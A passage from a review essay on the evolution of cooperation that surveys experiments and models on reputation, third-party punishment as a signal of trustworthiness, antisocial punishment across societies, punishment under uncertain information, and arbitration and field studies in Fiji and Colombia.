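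Participants also thought well of donors who helped a bad recipient. This is a problem for Stern Judging and for the punishing norm that looked most promising in the previous section, because both depend on observers condemning such help.

The effect of a neutral verdict on cooperation depends on how others treat people who receive one. Suppose that someone with a neutral reputation gets help half the time. In the public-assessment model with μ = 0.02, a donor who helps a bad recipient instead of refusing then raises their own chance of being helped later from 0.5 to 0.98, which is worth 0.48b. This gain exceeds c once b is more than about 2.1 times c. Donors then do better by helping the undeserving too, so nothing deters free-riding.

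Observers may instead leave the donor's reputation unchanged, as under Staying, so a donor with a good reputation loses nothing by refusing. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the judgements they observed match L1, one of the leading eight. Their experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because participants knew nothing about the donor beforehand, and an unchanged opinion of a stranger looks the same as a lukewarm one.

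### Does it matter whose group the recipient belongs to?

In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Wakaba Tateishi and Hirotaka Imada tested whether people pay more attention to the recipient's record when they judge members of their own group. People may do this because they think reputations count only within their group, and because a limited group is easier to keep track of. The researchers divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors in a giving game on a scale from 0 to 100.

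Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. As in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments, the rating for a justified refusal was close to neutral. Donors who helped a good recipient scored only about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one.

When donors helped, the recipient's record affected the donor's rating by about 6 points more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than if both belonged to the other group. When donors refused, this difference was about 1 point, and the data were compatible with no difference. People therefore excused refusals within the other group about as readily as refusals within their own.

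Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give money to each donor. The odds of saying yes were about three times as high for a donor who had refused a good recipient as for one who had refused a bad recipient, even though participants had rated the first donor lower. Tateishi and Imada suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who had given every time, but say they have no clear explanation. No money depended on the answers, but the question matters for the theory because a good reputation protects a justified refuser only if it leads others to help.

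In other experiments, people made real decisions about helping, and the recipient's record affected those decisions as expected. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation based cooperation*, found that donors sought out information about whom a recipient had refused, even at a cost, and gave more to those who had refused a bad person. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) saw the most cooperation when donors had this information. But in another experiment that Tateishi and Imada review, donors could buy it for a small fee, and those who helped selectively relied on the recipient's own acts alone about twice as often as they used both those acts and the purchased information.

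Tateishi and Imada note that Milinski's participants had to play the game and had more to remember, whereas their own participants only judged. This could explain why the record mattered in one experiment and not the other, although nobody has varied the memory load directly. If it does, people can recognise a justified refusal when someone lays out the facts, but often fail to do so when they are busy with their own social lives.

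### Why punishing could be a sign of trustworthiness

As argued in the previous section, a person who pays to punish can't be trying to save money. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) gives a different reason to think well of punishers. It concerns *third-party punishment*, in which a person pays to punish someone else for a selfish act that did not affect the punisher.

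In their model, a *chooser* decides whether to take on a *signaller* as a partner. Some signallers are trustworthy, meaning they do best by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while the rest do best by exploiting that partner. The chooser can't see which kind a signaller is, but can see whether the signaller punished a selfish person. Being chosen sometimes makes up for what the signaller loses by punishing. The crucial assumption is that this happens more often for trustworthy signallers.

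Jordan and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. Punishment deters future harm, so the victim or a community leader may reward the punisher, and the arrangements that make it worthwhile to be trustworthy should also make this reward larger. Trustworthy people also tend to have more partners, who can protect them from retaliation or join in the punishment.

A chooser should accept a signaller if

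(chance that a trustworthy person acts this way) / (chance that an exploitative person does) > L/G.

G is the share of trustworthy people multiplied by what a chooser gains from one, and L is the share of exploitative people multiplied by what a chooser loses to one. Suppose half of all signallers are trustworthy, and a chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to an exploitative one, so L/G is 2. Suppose also that 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people lose little by punishing. When helping is possible, 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people lose little by helping, independently of how much they would lose by punishing. These figures match ratios that Jordan and colleagues simulated.

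| What the chooser sees | Ratio | Chance that the signaller is trustworthy | Chooser's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 50% | −0.50 |
| Punished; could not help | 4.0 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Did not punish; could not help | 0.7 | 40% | −0.80 |
| Helped but did not punish | 5.3 | 84% | 0.53 |
| Punished but did not help | 0.9 | 47% | −0.59 |

If punishing is the only available signal, choosers should accept only punishers. Once signallers can also help, a punisher who does not help seems less trustworthy than a stranger, because not helping is stronger evidence against trustworthiness than punishing is for it. With the other numbers unchanged, choosers should reject such a punisher if more than 55% of trustworthy people can help with little sacrifice. Signallers then have no reason to punish, and in the simulations punishment became rarer as helping became more informative.

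This mechanism depends on differences between people that the models of indirect reciprocity leave out. In those models, punishing lowers everyone's payoff by the same α. An exploitative person would then find punishing as worthwhile as a trustworthy person would, so the ratio would be 1 and the chooser would learn nothing. An act that lowers a person's payoff is a sign of good character only if people of bad character would lose more by it or gain less from it.

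### How far did people trust punishers?

Jordan and colleagues tested the predictions online with 1,199 pairs of participants. The signaller first played a game in which one player could share money with another and an unaffected player could pay to punish selfishness. Depending on the condition, the signaller had the chance to punish, to share, or to do each once with different people. The pair then played a *trust game*. The chooser could send the signaller any part of a sum of money, the experimenters tripled it, and the signaller decided how much to return. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the signaller had done earlier, and signallers knew this.

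| | Punishing, only option | Punishing, helping also possible | Helping, only option | Helping, punishing also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra trust from choosers, in percentage points | 16 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money returned, in percentage points | 8 | −0.3 | 25 | 22 |

The extra amounts compare those who punished or helped with those who did not. When punishing was the only signal, choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. When choosers could also see whether the signaller had helped, punishing added little to their trust and did not help them predict what they would get back. Helping was the stronger signal throughout, and the option to punish did not weaken it.

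Fear of punishers probably doesn't explain why choosers sent them more money, since the signaller in the trust game has no way to retaliate. Jordan and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 800 choosers, half of whom played an ultimatum game instead, in which the other player can reject a low offer and leave both with nothing. Fear should matter more there, but choosers offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 in the trust game.

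The experiments confirm the model's predictions but don't test its central assumption, because Jordan and colleagues did not vary how much punishing cost different participants. They relied instead on the habits participants brought from daily life. They argue that this makes the results better evidence about life outside the laboratory, where people may punish out of anger without thinking about their reputation.

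### When punishing brings no credit

Earlier experiments by Pat Barclay found a smaller and less reliable benefit. In *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (2006), Canadian students played a public goods game, in which group members can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone equally. They could then pay to punish other players. The students did not know that the other players were computer programs.

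In the first study, 52 students who had met a persistent free-rider rated people who punish free-riders as more trustworthy, more group-focused and more worthy of respect than people who do not, but no nicer. In the second, 22 students played a single round with a free-rider and with a punisher and a non-punisher who had contributed equally, and then played a trust game. The students sent less to the free-rider than to the other two, but 15 of the 22 sent the punisher and the non-punisher the same sum.

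Barclay suspected that one round was too short, since a single low contribution might be a mistake and nobody could see the punishment improve the free-rider's behaviour. In a third study, 27 students therefore played five rounds, and the free-rider began to contribute towards the end. According to Barclay (2005), a doctoral thesis on the same research, punishers did earn more in later games once people had played repeatedly. Those who punished people who had not been free-riding did not earn more. Observers therefore don't approve of every costly act of punishment, as some of the CP norms in the previous section require.

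The size of the cost also matters. *The price you pay* (Nelissen, 2008) varied how much people had spent to punish unfairness, and found that participants preferred only the biggest spenders as partners and entrusted only them with more money. This fits the idea that observers treat the cost as evidence of the punisher's motive. A cheap punishment may therefore not earn the good reputation that any punisher gets in the models.

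Jordan and colleagues think their theory reconciles the mixed results, because Nelissen's participants had no information about helping, while Barclay's could see who had contributed. But Mifune, Li and Okuda (2020), in *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers*, report a result that does not fit. They asked 107 Japanese students to imagine two games. In one, the students rated an outsider who punished someone for keeping all the money above an outsider who did nothing. In the other, they rated a member of a public goods group who punished a free-rider below a member who did nothing.

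The theory can explain part of this. In the public goods game, the students already knew that both members had contributed everything, so they could learn little more about the punisher from the punishment. Mifune and colleagues then ran a second study with 127 students, in which the punisher had not played the public goods game and had no record of contributing. Students still rated the punisher below the non-punisher. This also counts against the idea that group members who punish look vengeful and that people dislike them for it. Mifune and colleagues suggest instead that observers doubt whether someone who withholds money from a group fund deserves punishment.

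### Trust, reward and fear

In a trust game, a chooser who sends money to a trustworthy person expects to get some of it back. In indirect reciprocity, a donor who helps someone with a good reputation gets nothing in return from that person. There is less evidence that people give to punishers when they can expect no return from them. Jordan and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Horita in which participants favoured punishers more strongly when they themselves stood to gain from having a cooperative partner. Mifune and colleagues report that participants in earlier public goods games did not reward punishers.

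In *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) had outsiders punish a selfish player, help the victim, or choose between the two, while a bystander watched and could pay them. Bystanders rewarded those who punished, but gave more to those who helped.

*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports the same preference from 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants in total. Participants saw people who compensated a victim as better partners than people who punished the wrongdoer, even when the participants were inclined to punish wrongdoers. People seem to anticipate this preference. In an experiment in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022), participants spent more on helping than on punishing, and more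 on both when others were watching.

A punisher can also get help from people who neither trust nor admire him. In *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2013), 163 students played a helping game in 19 groups. A donor could pay 1 Swiss franc to give a recipient 2. If the donor refused, the recipient could pay 1 franc to make the donor lose 2, so the punisher was the victim rather than a third party. A public display showed each recipient's punishment score, which rose when the recipient punished a refusal and fell when the recipient did not. Donors' records stayed hidden, so nobody could earn a reputation for generosity.

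Donors gave more often to recipients with high scores, and on average the extra help fully repaid what punishers had spent. After eight rounds, the experimenters stopped players in four groups from punishing but still let them see the old scores. Donors in these groups then stopped favouring punishers. dos Santos and colleagues conclude that players feared punishers and did not reward them for disciplining others. Four groups are a small sample for concluding that the scores no longer had an effect, but cooperation also declined in these groups, as it would if fear had been sustaining it.

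Fear has one advantage over trust as a basis for cooperation in large groups. dos Santos and Wedekind (2015), in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, simulated public goods games with n players. Each contribution of c is multiplied by m before everyone shares it, so a contributor loses c(1 − m/n). If one of the others will punish free-riders, contributing also avoids a loss of β, and the player comes out ahead by

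β − c(1 − m/n).

A player therefore needs to recognise only one punisher. Suppose a player in a group of ten forgets each of the other nine members' records with probability 0.2, and five of those nine are punishers. The player remembers all nine records only 13% of the time, but almost always remembers at least one punisher's. In the simulations, a reputation for punishing supported cooperation in larger groups and with more forgetting than a reputation for generosity did. Cooperation could still collapse once unconditional contributors had spread, because they didn't punish and free-riders could exploit them.

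### How a preference for punishers could evolve

Ozaki and Ihara found that a preference for helping punishers can evolve together with punishment itself, even though the helper gives up c and the benefits of the punishment go to everyone.

In the simulations, everyone has a helping score between 0 and 100, which rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. Punishing someone who refused a good recipient adds 10 points to a separate score that never falls. Some people add the two scores together when they judge a recipient, and others look only at the helping score. Each person has a threshold above which they consider a recipient good.

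Someone with a low threshold considers many people good, and so helps often. They also see many refusals as unjustified, and so punish often if they are inclined to punish at all. People who count punishment in a recipient's favour therefore direct more of their help to others who help a lot. Ozaki and Ihara explain that this link between punishing and helping is strongest while cooperation is becoming established, because thresholds then vary widely. At that stage, both punishers and the people who gave them credit earned more than others. The advantage was much less clear once everyone was cooperating.

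The result depends on an assumption that rules out the most troublesome punishers, free-riders who punish to gain a good reputation. A person whose threshold is so high that they never help anyone also never considers a recipient good, and so never punishes. In the previous section's calculations, people who punished everyone and helped nobody were among the deviants who could undermine a punishing norm.

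The link between punishing and helping may also be weaker in real people. When participants in Jordan and colleagues' experiment could both punish and help, punishers returned no more money than non-punishers who had made the same choice about helping. Jordan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with both options in which punishing and trustworthiness were uncorrelated.

### Telling a punisher from a free-rider

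People may trust punishers more than non-punishers without being able to tell punishers from free-riders. Testing Murase's hypothesis would require observers to compare a justified refuser, a free-rider and a punisher who all faced the same recipient, and none of these experiments included that comparison. Tanaka and colleagues came closest by including an option to throw money away, but that option harmed nobody.

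In the experiment by dos Santos and colleagues, observers could not have told free-riders who punished from justified punishers. A player who never helped anyone but punished every refusal would have had a top score, and donors would have helped that player as readily as any other punisher. Barclay's students could easily recognise the free-rider, but only because they saw what everyone contributed.

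The best evidence is that punishers in Jordan and colleagues' first condition returned 8 percentage points more than non-punishers. An observer who has seen a single act, and doesn't know whether the person helps, can therefore learn something from a punishment. The observer learns much less from the absence of punishment. In the condition with both options, 82% of signallers helped and only 30% punished, so at least 63% of the helpers did not punish. Under a CP norm, observers condemn people who let a bad recipient off, so they would often condemn people who help.

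Where few people watch each other's behaviour, observers have often seen only one act. Opinions are also closest to independent there, and in the previous section's calculations, no norm of punishing the bad was stable when opinions were independent. As more people watch each act, their opinions can become correlated enough to support such a norm, but they also see more of who helps, so they learn little new from punishment.

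## What happens when observers disagree about whether the punishment was deserved?

When Ann pays to punish Bob, Carl can rule out that she was trying to save money, but he can't tell from her payment whether Bob deserved it. People also pay to take revenge, to weaken a rival or to hurt someone they dislike, and a spiteful person who spends α on harming Bob loses as much as someone who punishes him for free-riding.

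*Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* provides some evidence for the first inference. In its four experiments, with 1,495 American participants, people thought worse of a punisher's character if the punisher had accepted payment. A bonus for punishing unfair offers also cut people's willingness to do so nearly in half. But a punisher who refuses payment could still have chosen the wrong target.

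### Four cases

| Ann's opinion of Bob | Carl's opinion of Bob | Why Ann punishes Bob | How it looks to Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | She thinks he deserves it | Deserved |
| bad | good | She thinks he deserves it | Undeserved |
| good | bad | Spite, revenge, rivalry or a wish to impress | Deserved |
| good | good | Spite, revenge, rivalry or a wish to impress | Undeserved |

Carl knows only his own opinion of Bob. If he likes Bob, he can't tell whether Ann punished Bob out of spite or because she honestly has a lower opinion of him. If he dislikes Bob, he may mistake a spiteful punishment for a just one. The most promising punishing norm in the earlier calculations approves of every punishment. This avoids condemning honest punishers, but it also gives spiteful punishers a good reputation.

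When Ann punishes Bob, how much Carl can learn about her from his own opinion of Bob depends on how much people agree. Suppose 98% of people follow that norm and 2% punish everybody. If opinions are independent and μ = 0.02, a follower punishes one person in eight, whether Carl likes that person or not. The probability that Ann is a follower is then 86%, whatever Carl thinks of Bob. At an opinion correlation of 0.5, followers punish about 52% of the people Carl dislikes but fewer than 2% of those he likes. The probability that Ann is a follower is then 96% if Carl dislikes Bob and 48% if he likes him. More agreement makes spiteful punishers easier to recognise, but it also makes Carl more likely to mistake a follower who honestly disagrees with him for one of them.

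### People who punish cooperators

In some places, people often punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each round. Each token put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from another player. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

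Herrmann and colleagues call a punishment *antisocial* if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in the three cities with the most antisocial punishment and the three with the least.

| City | Antisocial punishment | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | high | 10.0 | 9.9 |
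| Athens | high | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | high | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Nottingham | low | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | low | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | low | 9.3 | 18.0 |

Across all 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. Cities differed much less in how harshly people punished free-riders. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

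Private mistakes can't explain these punishments, because everyone saw the true contributions. Some players may have had a higher standard than their own behaviour suggests, and punished others to make them give still more. As this explanation predicts, cooperators who gave more were punished less in most cities. But revenge is a likelier motive in most places. Players who had been punished in the previous round spent more on punishing cooperators, an effect that was highly significant in seven cities. They didn't know who had punished them, but cooperators were the obvious suspects.

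Herrmann and colleagues also mention competitiveness and resentment of do-gooders. A competitive player in this game could punish without losing ground to the rest of the group on average, because paying one token to take three from one of the other three players also lowers those players' average by one. Someone who gives up money to punish may therefore still be trying to get ahead, so even the first inference needs a qualification.

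Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. An observer in Boston could usually assume that a punisher was disciplining a free-rider, but an observer in Muscat or Athens had less reason to assume this.

### Punishing on unreliable information

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), used almost the same game to study honest mistakes. Each of the 192 participants in Bonn received a separate report of what every other player had contributed. Depending on the condition, a report was accurate with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.5, and otherwise gave a random wrong number. Players knew how reliable the reports were.

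This experiment comes closer to private assessment than the others described here. At 50% accuracy, two players saw different figures for the same person about 74% of the time. If someone had contributed everything, each observer had a 25% chance of seeing a figure below half.

| Accuracy of reports | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Average tokens spent when they did | Average contribution | Share of possible gains achieved |
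|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 | 56% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 | about 46% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 | 10% |
| 50%, punishment impossible | – | – | 8.8 | 44% |

In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, players punished about twice as often when reports were unreliable, though a little more mildly. The researchers had expected doubt to make people punish less. When reports were 50% accurate, players would have earned considerably more if nobody had punished.

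A 10% error rate also kept groups from improving over time. With accurate reports, groups achieved 42% of the possible gains in the first five rounds and 69% in the last five, as free-riders learned to contribute. When reports were 90% accurate, the share fell from 48% to 44%.

For each point of punishment they received, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had contributed the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not vary significantly with the accuracy of the reports, so the punished players showed no sign of allowing for mistakes.

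People don't always disregard doubt in this way. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, by Baumann and Friehe, studied outsiders who could punish a player for taking from another, and found that the quality of the evidence affected how often they punished. Grechenig's participants belonged to the group that free-riders exploited, which may have made them quicker to act on a bad report. They also received new labels every round, so nobody could build a reputation for punishing fairly or unfairly.

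### Punishing for an audience

If observers reward punishers, people might punish without finding out whether the target deserves it. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) tested this in four studies with 10,343 Americans. Participants called "Actors" could sign a real online petition against someone accused of wrongdoing. One petition called for a university to fire a professor over tweets the petition described as racist. Before deciding, Actors could read news articles that gave the other side. "Evaluators" who supported the same political party then rated the Actors and could share up to 50 cents with them.

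On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats rated Actors who signed 24 points higher than those who did not, and Republicans rated them 22 points higher. Both groups also gave signers more money. The difference in ratings was larger among strong partisans (32 points for Democrats and 28 for Republicans) than among weak ones (19 and 18).

Evaluators preferred signers who had considered the other side. Democrats rated signers who had spent little time doing so about 10 points lower, and Republicans rated them about 5 points lower. Evaluators saw these signers as more loyal to the cause but less fair and less competent. Strong Republicans' overall ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups of signers.

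When Evaluators could see only whether Actors signed, more Actors signed without looking at the other side. When Evaluators could also see whether Actors had looked at the other side, more of them looked. Credit for punishing can therefore encourage careless punishment, but letting the audience see how someone reached the decision can discourage it.

Signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice, so we can learn little from these studies about whether people treat sacrifice as evidence. The Evaluators also belonged to the Actor's own party, and Jordan and Kteily had chosen petitions likely to appeal to that party. The ratings therefore mainly show how Ann looks to people inclined to agree with her about Bob.

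Jordan and Kteily (2024) found in *Punitive but Discerning* that the wish for a good reputation can lead people to punish even when it is doubtful that the target deserves it. But participants expected more credit for punishing in clear cases, and making punishment visible increased it at least as much in clear cases as in doubtful ones. Punishment carried out for an audience can therefore still be evidence that the target did something wrong.

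### What one punishment tells different observers

Carl has to use a single act to work out both what Bob did and what kind of person Ann is. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model how people do this, extending Radkani and Saxe (2023). The observers in their model assume that a punisher weighs the consequences for herself, the harm to the target, and how well the punishment fits the wrong. They use her choice to update their beliefs about how selfish she is, how biased she is against the target, how much she cares about justice, and how wrong the target's act was.

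Selfishness and bias are separate in this model. If Ann gives up a lot to punish Bob, that is evidence that she is not selfish, but she could still be biased against him.

Observers can draw different conclusions from the same punishment. As a simplified example, suppose Ann punishes Bob, and everyone was 80% sure beforehand that Ann is fair. A fair person punishes every bad person and no one else, while an unfair person punishes anybody. The observers differ only in what they thought of Bob before the punishment.

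| Belief that Bob is bad, before | Belief that Bob is bad, after | Belief that Ann is fair, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 17% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 95% | 99% | 79% |

Both observers reason correctly from what they already believed. The undecided observer learns a lot about Bob, while the observer who was nearly sure that Bob was good learns mostly about Ann and concludes that she is unfair.

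Radkani and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with 358 participants. They invented societies with unfamiliar acts, such as "daxing", so they could control participants' prior beliefs. An authority caught someone doing the act and either did nothing, punished mildly or punished harshly. Participants rated the act and the authority before and after learning of each response.

When participants knew nothing about the act but believed the authority cared about justice, punishment made them think the act considerably more wrong. The effect was roughly half as large if they believed the authority did not particularly care about justice. It was also much smaller if they already had a firm view of the act.

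Observers who thought the act was wrong saw an authority who punished it as much more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. Those who thought it harmless saw the punisher as less concerned with justice and strongly biased against the target. Punishing was free in this experiment, so it tests the second inference without the first.

*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports, from five further experiments, that people who approved of the punished act saw the punisher as less legitimate and were also less willing to obey the law.

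### When punishment brings opinions together

The objection that punishment leaves desert unresolved may not hold for the undecided observer in the table. If Carl has no opinion of Bob, or only a weak one, seeing Ann punish Bob can give Carl a reason to think that Bob deserved it. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) found that people infer how harmful an act was from the fact that someone was punished for it.

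This could supply some of the agreement that punishing norms need. It resembles recipient image scoring, in which observers think badly of anyone they see refused help. The strictest punishing norm condemns both helping the bad and punishing the good. If everyone watches every act and adopts the donor's apparent opinion of the recipient, the correlation between opinions under this norm rises from zero to about 0.6 at μ = 0.02, by the same calculation as for Stern Judging.

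But people can come to agree on something false. Suppose Dora has no opinion of Bob, sees Ann punish him, and now thinks he is bad with probability 83%. She then punishes him too, based only on what Ann did. A third observer who treats the two punishments as independent judgements will be 96% sure that Bob is bad. The evidence still justifies only 83%, because Dora added no information. If Ann was wrong about Bob, her mistake now looks better supported.

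Punishment therefore aligns opinions best when observers are undecided, see the same act and trust the punisher. Whether the shared opinion is correct depends on how much the punisher knows and whether later punishers have investigated for themselves. When observers already hold firm and opposite views, punishment mainly leads them to disagree about the punisher too.

### Taking the dispute to a third party

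Carl and Ann could also ask somebody else to settle their disagreement. Boyd and Mathew (2021) modelled *arbitration* between two people who repeatedly choose whether to help each other. A person who means to help sometimes fails without knowing it, so she believes she helped while her partner believes she refused. Without arbitration, he retaliates, she sees his retaliation as unprovoked, and cooperation can break down.

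In the strategy *arbitration tit-for-tat*, a partner who thinks he has been wronged asks a third party what happened. If the arbiter agrees with him, he may refuse to help the other partner once, and she accepts this and keeps helping. If the arbiter disagrees with him, he must accept a refusal from her. Either way, both are back in good standing after one round unless there is another mistake. This works even if they disagree with the ruling, as long as both act on it.

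How accurate must the arbiter be? Let a be the probability of a correct ruling. If mistakes are rare, someone who complains gains c when the arbiter is right, because he can save the cost of helping once. He loses b when the arbiter is wrong, because his partner refuses him. Complaining is worthwhile if ac > (1 − a)b, that is, if

a > b/(b + c).

At b = 3 and c = 1, the arbiter must be right at least 75% of the time. If each complaint also costs k, the threshold becomes (b + k)/(b + c), or about 88% for k = 0.5. When mistakes are common, the harder task is to deter deliberate refusals that people pass off as mistakes. An arbiter who is right 90% of the time is good enough even if half of all intended help fails. A coin toss would not work because free-riders would win half of their disputes.

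Boyd and Mathew also considered arbiters who favour well-connected people. Under a wide range of conditions, disfavoured people still do better by cooperating with favoured people than by avoiding them.

In *Third party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation*, Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) tested arbitration in experiments with a similar repeated game. Players who used arbitration and were forgiving earned the most on average. Lenfesty and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate ruling gives both players a public signal, which helps them agree on what to do next.

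Boyd and Mathew's model has no audience and no costly punishment. In Ann and Bob's case, an arbiter would rule on whether Bob was bad, and everyone would judge Ann's punishment by that ruling, as with the public institutions described earlier. But an arbiter accurate enough to settle disputes between partners can be too inaccurate to guide punishment. If one arbiter with 80% accuracy ruled on every act in the running example, followers of a norm of refusing to help bad people would earn 1.60, while followers of a norm of punishing them would earn only 0.70 (at α = 1.5 and β = 3), because one person in five would have an undeserved bad reputation.

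Small communities settle disputes this way. Boyd and Mathew cite the Ju/'hoansi foragers of Botswana, who discuss conflicts about food sharing as a group until they reach a consensus. Turkana pastoralists decide through community discussion who has violated a norm, and Fijian villagers discuss what people did, and why, over bowls of kava. These discussions can settle what Bob deserves before anyone acts against him.

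People may also prefer to leave punishment to a central authority. In the public goods game in *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups with different arrangements for punishing. The popularity of central punishment depended on the combination of how well players could observe one another's contributions and whether people refrained from punishing cooperators.

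### Harm that the community tolerates

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, agreement about the target seems to matter more than any sacrifice by the punisher. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich report in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* that villagers there cooperate intensively but generally won't pay to punish anyone in experiments. In the rare cases when someone persistently fails to contribute to village work, gossip ruins that person's reputation. Others, often people who already had a grudge, may then steal the person's crops anonymously. The community normally investigates thefts, but it ignores them when the victim has a bad reputation.

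These thieves profit from stealing, so they may be motivated by greed, and acting on a grudge doesn't suggest impartial justice either. The community tolerates the harm because its members agree that the victim has a bad reputation. The thieves avoid a bad reputation but don't earn a good one, and would be unlikely to earn one anyway because they act in secret. The model that Bhui and colleagues base on this example likewise gives each person a single reputation shared by the whole community. Stealing damages the thief's reputation only if the victim's is good.

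Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities where opinions sometimes differed. Participants looked at photographs of the adults in their community and marked those they considered especially generous or selfish. In separate games, they could give money to these people, take money from them, or pay 1,000 pesos to make one of them lose 4,000. They made all these decisions privately.

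The table shows correlations between being rated selfish and being targeted. "Personal" compares a participant's own rating of someone with how that participant treated them. "Community" compares how widely people rated someone selfish with how widely they targeted that person, after allowing for the personal effects.

| Community | Punishing: personal | Punishing: community | Taking: personal | Taking: community |
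|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Lowland | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Highland | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Altiplano | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.24 | −0.16 |

In three communities, people punished those they personally considered selfish, and they also punished those with a selfish reputation in the community. In the highland community, too few people punished to give a clear result. In every community, people tended to take from those they personally considered selfish, but community reputation was linked to taking only in the highland community. Bhui and colleagues' theory predicts that people with generally bad reputations will be the preferred victims, so this evidence only partly supports it.

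In the coastal and altiplano communities, people whom many rated generous were often rated selfish by many others. In the coastal community, people widely seen as generous were also somewhat more likely to be punished. Redhead and colleagues suggest that such punishment may be antisocial, or that some wealthy people look generous to one part of the community and selfish to another. In the second case, the punishers would have thought they were punishing selfishness, while the targets' admirers would have seen an attack on a generous person.

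Punishers also behaved differently across communities. In the lowland community, people who punished more also gave more and took less. In the coastal and altiplano communities, punishers tended to take more and were not especially generous. An observer who knew only that someone had paid to punish would therefore have been right to think well of that person in the lowland community but wrong in the other two.
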